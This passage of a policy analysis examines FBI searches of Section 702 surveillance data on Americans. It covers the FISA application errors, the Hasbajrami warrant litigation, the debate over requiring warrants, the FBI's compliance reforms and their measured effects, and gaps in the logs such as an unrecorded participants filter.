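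In the best-known case, the FISC allowed the FBI to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, based on an inaccurate application. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the application contained 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE public radio's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. One problem was that the FBI overstated the credentials of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports it had used, in a description his handling agent had not approved, according to a passage from the inspector general quoted in emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021). The Justice Department later declared at least some of the Page applications invalid, and the FBI's director agreed that there had been illegal surveillance,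 according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds ‘significant lapse’*.

The inspector general then checked whether other applications had similar problems. Under the Woods Procedures, the FBI must keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. Auditors sampled 29 applications from eight field offices. Four had no file, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020).

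Most of the errors were small. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in September 2021 that the department had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. The auditors found over 200 more statements that lacked support in the files, although the FBI and NSD later found the support elsewhere. The auditors also found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved since January 2015, or nearly 3 percent.

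An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that the audit was much less alarming than its summary suggested, because the errors it found could not plausibly have misled the court, unlike those in the Page case. That seems true of most of the errors. The main reason for caution is that the Justice Department, which submits the applications, also decided which errors were material.

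More fundamentally, the files can show that an agent had support for the statements in an application, but not that the agent left something out. An application can be accurate line by line and still mislead a judge by omitting a fact that weakens the case for surveillance.

Still, an application leaves a detailed record of what the FBI told the judge, so the inspector general could compare each statement with the evidence years later. Auditors could not do this with most of the FBI's searches before 2019, because nobody had written down the reasons for them. Some of the benefit of a warrant process comes from the paperwork, and an agency can require similar paperwork without involving a judge, as the FBI eventually did for searches on Americans.

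### The Hasbajrami case

The courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant for these searches. The main case concerns Hasbajrami, a permanent resident arrested in September 2011. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from warrantless Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He then pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal.

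The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The court held that the government needs no warrant to collect an American's emails with a lawfully targeted foreigner. But it thought that searching the stored emails for information about an American should count as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and that the search must itself be reasonable.

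The judges drew on a Supreme Court ruling that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it. They worried that Section 702 gathers so much that searching the collection for Americans starts to look like a general warrant, with which officials can search almost anyone. They also thought it mattered whose database the FBI was searching, since it is harder to call a search ordinary police work when an agency is looking through a vast store of foreign intelligence rather than its own case files. The court didn't know enough about the searches on Hasbajrami to rule on them, so it sent the case back.

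In December 2024 Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall became the first judge to hold that such searches require a warrant unless an exception applies. Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries* reports that a declassified version of her opinion came out the following month. The foreign intelligence exception applies only if the government's purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would be highly likely to hinder the collection of urgent information. She ruled that the searches met the first condition but not the second. The FBI had run them over many months, with no emergency and no risk of losing evidence, and she found it "simply inconceivable" that a warrant would have frustrated the government's aims.

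Hasbajrami gained little from this. Judge DeArcy Hall let the government keep the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before anyone could have expected them to know they needed a warrant. She also limited her conclusion with the words "at least as applied in this case", quoted in the legal blog post *E.D.N.Y.: Sec. 702 FISA searches require a warrant for U.S. persons*.

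The FISC takes the opposite view. It held in 2024 that the government doesn't need a warrant, because its procedures for collecting, handling and searching the messages, taken together, satisfy the Fourth Amendment. An earlier unpublished ruling had held that a query is not a separate search. A critic in Lawfare stresses that Judge DeArcy Hall's opinion stands alone. The courts probably disagree partly because the FISC reviews rules for a whole programme, while Judge DeArcy Hall was reviewing a particular set of searches in one man's case.

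The case went back to the Second Circuit, where it was still pending in March 2026. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) argues in a brief that the searches were unreasonable even if an exception applied, because they lacked the core safeguards courts expect of electronic surveillance. If the appeals court agrees that the FBI needs a warrant, trial judges in its region could exclude evidence from warrantless searches, but the FISC could go on approving procedures that allow such searches. The ruling would do little for people the FBI searches for but never prosecutes, because they have no trial at which to object.

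### The argument for a warrant, and the case against

Congress could write a warrant requirement into the law. The House almost approved one in April 2024, but the vote was tied. At least three bills introduced since then (S.3893, S.4082 and H.R.7901) would require a warrant to access Americans' information in Section 702 data. The Brennan Center supports requiring a warrant or an individual FISA order because, it says, self-policing by the FBI and the Justice Department "isn't working".

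The strongest objection to requiring a warrant is that the FBI often searches before it knows enough to get one. The intelligence agencies describe these searches as a first step in detecting threats, when they may not yet have probable cause. Reformers can answer that the Fourth Amendment is meant to prevent searches without probable cause. The Second Circuit was troubled by searches on Americans "without any reason to believe" that they were involved in a crime, or even that the database held anything about them.

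That reply is convincing for the searches on campaign donors, but much less so for the hospital administrator whose email address is on a hacker's list. She is a potential victim, so the FBI could never show that she is a foreign agent. It might also be unable to show that the database probably contains anything about her, since most searches find nothing. Under a strict warrant rule, the FBI might not be able to run the search.

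One solution is to ask the victim for consent. RISAA already does something like this for members of Congress. If the FBI wants to search for a member's name only to add detail to a warning about foreign spies, it needs the member's consent or an urgent reason to proceed without it. A similar exception could cover many victims, though it would be awkward when there are thousands of them or when contacting them might alert the hackers.

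Delay is the other main objection. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators at his confirmation hearing that getting a warrant "in real time" was incompatible with protecting Americans. An emergency exception, which both the 2018 rule and Walton's 2009 order had, would cover the most urgent cases. The searches on Hasbajrami show that some investigations leave plenty of time to get a warrant.

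The FBI's experience gives the worry some support, however. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that requests to search for politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects had sometimes waited weeks or months for internal approval. Some thought this was appropriate for such searches. Others in the FBI and NSD feared that staff were already avoiding useful searches because of the paperwork and audits, and might miss a threat. Having to apply to a court would presumably deter more staff, although nobody has measured how many useful searches the existing rules prevent.

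The workload would depend on when the FBI needed the warrant. If it needed one only to open results, most searches would never reach a judge. At the 2025 hit rate of 28 percent, that year's 7,413 search terms would have led to roughly 2,000 applications, before any exceptions. That is a lot for a court that dealt with 606 probable-cause targets in the same year, but it would be manageable with more judges and staff. The workload objection was far stronger in 2022, when the FBI used about 16 times as many terms. Waiting for results would also make probable cause easier to show, since the agent would at least know that the database contained a match.

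Exceptions could undo much of this. Critics of Judge DeArcy Hall's opinion argue that the government could get around her rule by routinely claiming that a warrant would cause harmful delay. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could write a narrower exception. A rule for all searches on Americans would also be easier to audit than the 2018 rule, which depended on the agent's purpose. Only the agent knows that purpose, whereas an auditor can often check whether a search term identifies an American, although a mislabelled search would still bypass the judge.

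### What reaches the judge

I think the case for a warrant is strongest when an agent wants to read an American's messages and has time to ask for one. A judge doesn't have to answer for missed attacks the way an FBI supervisor does, and so can more easily refuse a weak request. The agent also has to state the facts supporting the request before seeing the messages, which makes it harder to invent a justification later. If a warrant had been required for the list of 19,000 donors, someone would have had to justify each name, or the list as a whole, to a judge.

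A warrant requirement does much less about searches that nobody brings to court. The FISC did not discover the alert list by reading applications, and it could not have learned from them how many crime-only searches the FBI had failed to report. It depended on NSD to find and describe violations. NSD's notices had also shown the judges that the FBI was defending searches that its auditors considered improper. By September 2021, NSD had told the court informally that it would leave any such disagreement out of future notices.

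## Which changes reduced the violations, and at what cost?

Between June 2021 and April 2024 the FBI changed almost every step of searching Section 702 data. In the year after the last change, NSD found 127 improper U.S. person queries. Earlier, a single carelessly run batch of queries had produced thousands. Most of the drop happened because FBI staff searched far less. They also searched more carefully, and much of that improvement seems to have come from the earliest and simplest changes. Nobody has studied whether the bureau misses threats as a result.

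### A new default

In June 2021 the FBI changed its search tool DIVS so that it left out Section 702 data unless the user asked for it. In August it made the same change to its main Section 702 database, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls System 1. Justice Department leaders had ordered both changes. The FBI could also add a reminder that the data was being left out, in case users had meant to include it.

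The new default required one extra click from staff and eliminated most of the accidental searches. The FISC noticed a "precipitous decline" in U.S. person queries over the next three months, and thought the new default was the "only apparent explanation".

The court probably gave the default too much credit. U.S. person queries fell 93 percent between the first and second halves of 2021, from 3,171,012 to 223,041, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). But almost all the queries in the first half came from a few large batches that one person ran to find potential victims of a Russian hacking campaign. The total would have dropped sharply once that work ended, regardless of the default. The FBI also started restricting large batches in June.

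### A lawyer for every batch

The new batch rule required an FBI lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more queries. In principle, a user could avoid it by splitting a long list into batches of 99. In September 2023 the FBI extended the rule to batches of any size.

Reviewing batches is a good use of a lawyer's time, because one conversation can prevent thousands of violations. The workload was also small. The FBI approved 51 batches between March and May 2022, and only two in the nine months from September 2023.

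NSD reviews every batch. It traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batches run from 2019 to 2021, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that NSD found only two that failed the query standard after the rule was extended. This record is excellent, but it covers only the roughly 30 batches the FBI ran between September 2023 and May 2025.

The FBI continued to use the tool under the rule, running 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. As an example of its use, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes an analyst who has the contact list from a terrorist's phone and wants to check all the numbers at once.

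### Reasons before results

In autumn 2021 the FBI replaced its menu of ready-made reasons with a text box where users had to explain in their own words why they expected a search on an American to find something. They still wrote the explanation only after running the search, and they could view metadata, such as who had written to whom, without writing one. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) later discovered that some staff had also found ways to read the contents of messages without giving an explanation.

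In September 2023 the FBI moved the box so that it came before the search, which closed these workarounds. The change also made the reasons more trustworthy, because users could no longer base them on the results.

NSD believes the written reasons have probably reduced violations, and the inspector general agrees. Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval even for searches on foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that the lawyers were keeping up and that agents appreciated the "top cover" of having someone else's approval on file.

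The FBI also tried training again, this time based on agreed guidance. In November 2021, NSD worked with the FBI and ODNI on this detailed guidance, which included examples of proper and improper searches. From 2022, staff had to complete a three-part online course every year to keep their access.

### Senior approval for sensitive names

In March 2022 the FBI began requiring its Deputy Director's approval for searches on politicians, candidates, political organisations and the news media, and a lawyer's approval for searches on religious organisations and their leaders. Justice Department leaders ordered the change after the department's National Security Division found several improper searches on sensitive subjects, including one on a member of Congress.

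Paul Abbate, who was Deputy Director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he considered whether each search was necessary as well as legal. He sometimes sent requests back to be narrowed. He recalled refusing several, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered two or three refusals.

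The FBI couldn't confirm the number because it keeps no record of the requests it turns down. The inspector general recommended that it start one, such as a simple spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. That argument is poor because a list of refusals would be the most direct evidence of what the approval rule prevents.

In the year after RISAA, staff labelled 1,075 queries as sensitive, and NSD found none that failed the query standard. It found nine sensitive queries that lacked the required approval. For seven of these, all concerning the media, the user had written on the form that the Deputy Director needed to approve them. The lawyer who checked the form didn't remind the user to get his approval, and the user ran the queries without it.

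### "FISA jail"

The FBI introduced escalating penalties for negligence in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the rules. After a second finding of negligence, the employee must sit in on an NSD audit, and a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for two weeks to a year. Since July 2024, people who approve improper searches can also face penalties.

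The FBI has rarely used these penalties. It judged more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. Five of the six employees had not applied the standard thoughtfully, for example by running searches that their training had specifically warned against. The sixth had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without having to write a reason. None of the six had a second finding against them. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct in searches on members of the media.

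Staff were still nervous, and some called the consequences "FISA jail". An investigation could leave someone waiting months for an outcome, even if it found no negligence. The inspector general says that the FBI can suspend a person's access during an investigation but sometimes chooses not to, for instance when someone has made a typing error. But the government fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) states that anyone involved in a violation loses access immediately, pending review. Either the FBI has become stricter or the fact sheet oversimplifies. If the fact sheet is right, an agent who misspells an email address could lose an important tool, at least for a while.

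The FBI also began judging the heads of its field offices partly on compliance, which can affect their bonuses and promotions. The inspector general could not tell whether this helped.

### Approval and audit of every search

RISAA completed the series in April 2024 by requiring prior approval and a later audit for every search that the FBI labels as a U.S. person query. An FBI lawyer now examines each query beforehand, and an FBI auditor and an NSD lawyer examine it afterward.

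Before this, NSD sampled searches from selected offices and reached some smaller offices only once every four years. Auditing every labelled search replaced estimates with a full count, but the audit still does not cover searches that users label as foreign.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General used this count in its October 2025 review. NSD had audited 9,089 U.S. person queries from the year after RISAA took effect and found 127 violations, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent.

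| What went wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| User mistyped the search term | 37 |
| Search was too broad, usually because the user left out an agreed limit | 13 |
| User had too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| User had no lawyer's approval | 49 |
| User gave an inadequate written reason | 3 |
| User had no approval from the Deputy Director | 7 |

The first three rows cover the 68 queries that failed the query standard. The other 59 met the standard but broke a procedural rule. Nearly half of the 49 searches run without a lawyer's approval took place in the first two months, while staff were still getting used to the requirement.

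The serious problem before 2022 was people searching without a good reason, and only 18 of the 9,089 queries, or about one in 500, were of that kind. Most of the other 50 failures happened when someone ran an approved search incorrectly. Users fill in an approval form and then enter the search separately in System 1, which witnesses described as "clunky" and "brittle". The witnesses would like the form built into the database, but System 1 is too old for that. Better software would probably prevent more of the remaining errors than further training or penalties.

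These results depend on NSD's legal judgements and cover only one year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has since sued ODNI to obtain a FISC opinion that the group says describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702, so the first year may have been unusually good.

### Fewer searches, or better ones?

The FBI's violations fell both because staff ran fewer queries and because a smaller share of those queries were improper. The query counts in this table cover years running from December to November, and the last column shows the share of audited queries that failed the query standard.

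| Year | U.S. person queries | Share failing the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.75% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

Between 2021 and 2024 the number of queries fell about 540-fold, while the failure rate fell about 12-fold. To see how much each contributed, suppose that the failure rates applied to all of the FBI's U.S. person queries. There would then have been about 279,000 failures in 2021 and about 41 in 2024. (The first number is very close to the court's total of 278,000, but this is probably a coincidence, since the court's total covers different dates.)

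Running fewer queries reduced violations much more than running them more carefully did. At the 2021 violation rate, 5,518 queries would have produced about 520 violations, while nearly three million queries at the 2024 rate would have produced about 22,000.

The Russian hacking case exaggerates the contrast because it accounts for most of the 2021 total. But the conclusion also holds from 2022 to 2024, when the number of queries fell about 22-fold and the failure rate only about fourfold.

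A more serious problem is that the counts and failure rates cover different sets of searches. The yearly counts include each U.S. person term once, however many times staff searched for it. The failure rates for 2021 and 2022 come from the searches NSD sampled for review.

Small samples can also produce misleading rates. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the FBI's official rate of query violations was 5.29 percent, mostly because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that the rate would have been 1.61 percent without that person's searches. The 5.29 percent figure includes procedural violations, so it isn't comparable with the other rates, but it suggests that the decline was less steady than the table implies.

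The declines in the number of searches and in the failure rate also overlap, because accidental searches and careless batches were numerous and likely to break the rules, so eliminating them reduced both. The calculation shows how much of the fall in violations came from each decline, but not how much any one reform contributed.

### Which reforms did most of the work

The inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The timing of the reforms still gives some clues about their effects.

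The most useful evidence is a pair of internal FBI audits, which covered both Section 702 data and information from ordinary FISA surveillance. The first sampled 2,159 queries from the year to March 2021 and found that 82 percent met the standard. The second sampled 558 queries from July 2021 to March 2022 and found that 96 percent did. (The FBI's "14% improvement" therefore meant 14 percentage points.)

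The failure rate had dropped from 18 percent to 4 percent before the FBI introduced penalties or required approval for every U.S. person query. The main changes by then were the new default, lawyers' approval for large batches, free-text reasons and the joint guidance. In NSD's figures, too, nearly three-quarters of the percentage-point fall in the failure rate had happened by 2022.

Most of the improvement came too early to be explained by having several people review every query, although the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board suggests that this review probably drove it. The review may explain the later gains, and a lawyer who asks for facts before a search must stop some bad ones.

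The timing also raises doubts about how much RISAA reduced the number of queries. ODNI's report, quoted in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*, attributed the large drop in 2024 to "changes reflected in RISAA". The law took effect on 20 April 2024, almost five months into the counting year. Even if the FBI had run all 5,518 of that year's queries before then, its pace would have been only about a quarter of the 2023 average. The pace must therefore have fallen at least fourfold before the law took effect.

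The changes of September 2023 are a more likely cause. That month the FBI began requiring a reason before each search, extended the approval rule to all batches, and removed Section 702 data from DIVS altogether. The penalties were also new. RISAA later made several of these policies law, so ODNI may have had them in mind too, but the FBI had adopted them without waiting for Congress.

### What happened to the useful searches

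A fall in searches does harm only if some of the missing searches would have been worth running. The country lost nothing when agents stopped searching surveillance data by accident or looking up thousands of campaign donors, but it might suffer serious harm if an analyst skipped checking a threatened hospital's email address because it was too much trouble.

Several witnesses from the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division told the department's Office of the Inspector General that some people were concluding that searches were not worth the effort. The paperwork takes time, auditors may ask about a search weeks later, and most searches find nothing.

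The witnesses based their accounts of reluctance to run searches mostly on conversations with colleagues. None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves. That is somewhat reassuring, although people who are avoiding part of their job have an obvious reason not to tell an inspector. Witnesses also said that ordinary approvals generally came promptly and that the long delays affected requests that went to the Deputy Director.

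The FBI, NSD and the inspector general had not analysed why searches fell, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in April 2026 that there was still no systematic study. One could start by sampling recent investigations, identifying justified searches that agents had skipped, and running them to see what the agents had missed. Without a test of this kind, the fear that agents are missing threats is plausible but untested.

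The Justice Department has also heard anecdotes about staff reading through Section 702 messages manually when they could have searched them. A person who reads through a target's messages may see far more about uninvolved Americans than a narrow search would have shown. If this is common, fewer searches may not be a gain for privacy, even though the FISC wrote in April 2024 that the drop in queries by itself showed that the FBI's searching had become less intrusive.

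Some of the burden looks unnecessary. The inspector general thought it wasteful for two offices to check every search, and recommended that NSD keep checking them all while the FBI's auditors focus on other work. The FBI has created a faster process for people with three or fewer violations caused by typing errors. Almost every witness wanted a practice system for new staff to learn to write searches without risking a violation, but System 1 is also too old to support one.

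The FBI's auditors developed a separate training tool, the Query Assistant, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk. Some witnesses worried that it would make the problem worse, because an analyst might give up on a good search rated high risk that only needed a better explanation.

### The rise in 2025

U.S. person queries rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413. Sensitive searches rose faster, from 227 to 839. This could be because staff were becoming more comfortable with the rules, as the FBI has suggested for batch and sensitive searches. The bureau also cited operational need, but told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had not formally examined the reasons.

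Part of the overall rise may have come from legal disclosure obligations rather than confidence. The ban on crime-only queries has an exception for material that prosecutors must disclose to defendants, and the FBI said it had more of these obligations in 2025. It ran 114 crime-only queries in 2024 and 1,081 using U.S. person terms in 2025, although the later figure includes repeated queries. Crime-only queries could account for as much as half of the overall rise.

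The additional searches in 2025 also left the FBI with about as many hits as in 2024. The hit rates that Nextgov/FCW reported, 38 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, work out to roughly 2,100 successful queries each year. If many of the extra searches were for court disclosure rather than to find threats, their low yield is weak evidence that the FBI missed little by searching less in 2024.

The most worrying searches to lose would be those for possible victims. *Section 702 by the Numbers* reports 786 such searches in 2025, about a tenth of the total. The current rules would still allow batches as large as those in the Russian hacking case if a lawyer approved them, and in an emergency the FBI could search before getting approval. It has not yet had to try this at anywhere near that scale.

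## Do the logs show every search?

The evidence that the FBI now searches less, and more carefully, comes almost entirely from logs that its own software generates. In August 2024, four months after RISAA took effect, NSD's lawyers learned of a feature that let staff pull up an American's messages without creating a log entry, giving a reason or getting a lawyer's approval. The FBI's records also leave out Americans whom staff have labelled as foreigners, and requests that the Deputy Director turned down.

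### The participants filter

Suppose an agent is investigating a foreign hacker and wants to see what a particular American has written to him. She can type the American's email address into System 1, the FBI's main Section 702 database, and follow the usual steps of giving a written reason and getting a lawyer's approval.

Until early 2025 she could also get to the messages with a few clicks in the "advanced filter function". She picked an FBI case number, or one of the hacker's accounts, from a drop-down menu. The software then listed the "participants" who had been in touch with the accounts under surveillance and how many times each appeared. She selected the American and read that person's messages.

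This had looked like sorting an inbox by sender, which only rearranges messages already there, so nobody had thought of it as a query. The FBI's internal auditors still treat sorting and "certain filtering" as steps a user takes after a query.

NSD's lawyers looked at how the feature worked and consulted the FBI's technical staff. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they found that selecting a participant ran a new query of the raw messages, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting. Each use therefore had to meet the query standard, and each use on an American also needed an approval, a reason and a record.

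None of these existed, because the FBI used prompts and logging only for actions it recognised as queries. RISAA's audit of every U.S. person query did not help, since it covered only queries the FBI had identified as such.

### How it came to light

NSD's lawyers have no direct access to System 1. They work from logs that the FBI sends them, which could not have revealed the participants filter. But when they visit field offices to audit searches or give training, they sometimes watch staff use the system. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that they have occasionally spotted features this way that lead to violations, and the filter seems to have been one.

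NSD promptly told the FISC about the filter. In September 2024 the court ordered the government to report whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether those queries followed the rules. NSD sent an interim update in December and its conclusions in February 2025. It also directed the FBI to switch the filter off.

The filter therefore stayed on for at least four months after NSD learned of it. The lawyers needed time to work out what it did, and System 1 is hard to modify. But the lawyers suspected from the start that staff were running unrecorded queries, and the FBI could have suspended the filter while they investigated.

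Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the filter so that the software records each use as a query and shows the user the standard prompts. NSD decided the new version was lawful, and the FBI switched it back on.

### How much did the logs miss?

NSD could not check the old searches individually, so it estimated how many met the standard. It reasoned that if an agent's original search met the standard, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches probably did too, because each covered a narrower set of the same messages.

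That is a reasonable guess for two of the standard's three tests. An agent with a proper purpose for reading a hacker's messages usually still has one when she narrows them down, and a narrower search is better tailored. The argument is weaker on justification, because a hacker's account may be very likely to contain foreign intelligence while his exchanges with an American landlord contain none. A good reason to search the whole account is not always a good reason to search for one person in it, so NSD's estimate has a weakness similar to that of the government's old defence of batch queries.

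The agent was often entitled to read all the hacker's messages anyway, and filtering spared her from reading everyone else's. But Congress wrote the extra rules because searching for a particular American is different from coming across one while reading.

NSD still thought that any searches on Americans through the filter had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. It also recognised that some might have concerned politicians or journalists, or been run only to find evidence of a crime. It found no sign of such searches, but without a log it had little chance of finding any.

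The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says that the true number of U.S. person queries in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that the reported gains in compliance cannot be taken at face value.

A rough calculation supports the critics on the compliance rate. In the year after RISAA, NSD found 127 violations among 9,089 logged U.S. person queries, which is 98.6 percent compliance. The filter was running for most of that year. Each use of it on an American would have been a violation because it lacked a lawyer's approval. If staff used it that way 1,000 times, or about three times a day across the bureau, there would have been 1,127 violations among 10,089 queries, and compliance would have been about 89 percent. But most of the added violations might have been procedural, and the share of searches with a good reason might have barely changed.

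The long-term fall in searching is much less in doubt. A thousand extra searches would be a tiny addition to the nearly three million query terms of 2021, but a substantial one to the 5,518 of 2024. RISAA may also have pushed some staff towards the filter, because it made ordinary searches slower and left the filter as easy to use as before. No evidence shows that this happened, but if it did, the shift would appear in the official figures as a fall in searches.

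The Brennan Center also calls the filter an "evasion" of RISAA, but nothing public suggests that the FBI built it to avoid the rules or that staff knew their clicks counted as queries.

### The ruling of March 2026

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gave a more favourable account on 2 April 2026. It treated the filter issue as one the Justice Department had settled, because the FBI now records each use. A week later, The New York Times reported that the FISC had objected to filter tools at several agencies.

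The court's opinion is classified, so the public has to piece it together. These points are fairly firm:

- The court issued an opinion and order on 17 March 2026. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, confirmed this in a letter quoted in Wyden's office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*.
- The judge had a problem with how the government proposed to handle certain technical tools. The administration's own unclassified talking points say that its approach "could present deficiencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. They gave the government until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal.
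- The court still renewed the programme for another year, until March 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* attributes the end date to three anonymous people.

The details about the filters rest on press reports. One of Nextgov/FCW's anonymous sources said the judge was concerned about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Times reported the legal reasoning, which Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed. Under that reasoning, an analyst who starts with a lawful search on a foreign target is running a U.S. person query once she narrows the results to an American's messages. The agencies would have to "re-engineer the filter tools" to follow the rules for such queries, according to a Times passage quoted by The American Prospect (2026).

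The most damaging claim is that the FBI had a second filter. The Brennan Center, citing the Times and The Washington Post, says that after the Justice Department shut down the first tool, the FBI used a similar one without following RISAA's rules, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". It adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly had such tools too. *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), an article on the VPN review site VPNLab.io, says WIRED reported in October that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records.

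If these reports are right, the FBI's count of U.S. person query terms for 2025 is also too low, and NSD accepted a second filter that ran queries even though it had already worked out that the first one did. It isn't clear how the second filter relates to the participants filter that the FBI rebuilt in 2025.

People who know what the opinion says describe it very differently. The talking points describe a possible flaw in a proposed approach. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee and a longstanding critic of the programme, told colleagues in an April letter that the court had found "major compliance problems", but gave no details (Wyden, 2026). By June he was using stronger language, writing of "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). The talking points and Wyden's account could both be accurate, because the judge may have described past violations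 while ruling on how the tools should work in future.

The Justice Department was appealing the ruling in April, according to a Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The government has not released the opinion. Cotton and Warner asked it to do so by 15 May, and it ignored them, according to Wyden's office. Federal law requires the government to declassify significant FISC opinions within 180 days, which made 13 September the deadline for this one. The year before, ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 opinion, which describes the first filter, two days before its 180-day deadline. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the government is breaking the law by withholding the opinion.

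EPIC, which sued for the opinion on 24 November, points out that this order has been the programme's only legal basis since Section 702 lapsed. The public therefore cannot read the rules that now govern these searches.

### Americans labelled as foreigners

A search on an American can also go uncounted because an agent labelled the search term as foreign, usually by mistake.

After RISAA, NSD reviewed 11,165 searches labelled as foreign and found that 66 of them, about 0.6 percent, were U.S. person queries. One user relying on outdated guidance ran 37 of the 66. A lawyer had approved seven, and only the label was wrong on those. The other 59 had no approval. Two of the 66 also fell into a sensitive category.

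Suppose FBI staff run 100,000 searches labelled as foreign. At the 0.6 percent rate, about 600 of them are searches on Americans. If approvals follow the pattern in NSD's reviews, a lawyer has approved about 60 and nobody has approved the other 540. All 600 are missing from the published count of U.S. person queries and from the audit that is supposed to cover every such query. NSD will find only the ones that turn up in a sample.

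Many of the 600 could still be justified searches with the wrong label. But users don't have to write a reason for a search they label as foreign, so an auditor who finds a mislabeled one may have to ask the user what it was for, sometimes weeks later.

The 0.6 percent is uncertain. Most of the searches behind it came from reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, which NSD did not choose to represent the whole FBI. NSD also took one random sample from across the FBI, covering May and June 2024, and found two wrong labels among 498 searches. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent, or between 50 and 1,400 hidden searches in the example.

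Staff also make the opposite mistake and label foreigners as Americans. This protects people more than the rules require, but it inflates the published count. In December 2024 the government reported 56 Americans labelled as foreign and 261 foreigners labelled as American, including 113 labelled that way deliberately to test the software. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the FBI still had to make these records more accurate.

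### Missing logs and automatic searches

The FBI's internal auditors did not obtain logs from a second search system, which the inspector general calls System 2, until March 2025. Their audit was meant to cover every U.S. person query, but for almost eleven months after RISAA took effect it left out those run in System 2. NSD now receives weekly logs from both systems, so outside lawyers may have reviewed the searches that the internal auditors missed.

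Software can also run searches that no person started. System 1 had standing alerts that automatically marked messages, and some of these alerts may have amounted to queries. One alert was supposed to mark empty messages, but it sometimes marked messages that contained information. The FBI's deletion software could treat any marked message as reviewed by a person and keep it longer than the rules allow. The FBI switched this alert off in October 2024. It cannot tell how many messages it kept too long, because its records don't distinguish marks made by alerts from marks made by people. The court thought the harm was probably small, since messages marked as empty contain little.

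One NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers that the agency was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333, without having to confirm that the searches met the Section 702 standard. The order governs foreign surveillance outside FISA and defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government argued that internal policies narrowed the difference enough for the searches to comply. In March 2025 the judges said that the information they had did not fully support this argument, and ordered the government to provide more.

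### Requests that were turned down

The FBI refuses to list the sensitive requests that its Deputy Director turns down, which leaves another gap in the record. It objected to the work involved and told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that only approved requests lead to searches. It described the others as "draft requests not formally approved".

A refused request exposes nobody's messages, as the FBI says. But without a list of refused requests, overseers cannot tell why sensitive searches rose almost fourfold in 2025, the year Dan Bongino took over as Deputy Director. Staff may have asked more often, or Bongino may have refused less often than his predecessor. One FBI witness thought the two men took a similar approach, at least in Bongino's first weeks.

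A list would also show whether an agent whose request was refused tried again with a different explanation, or ran the search anyway under a label that didn't require the Deputy Director's approval. The inspector general noted that there do not seem to be many requests, so keeping the list should not take much work.

### What a compliance rate counts

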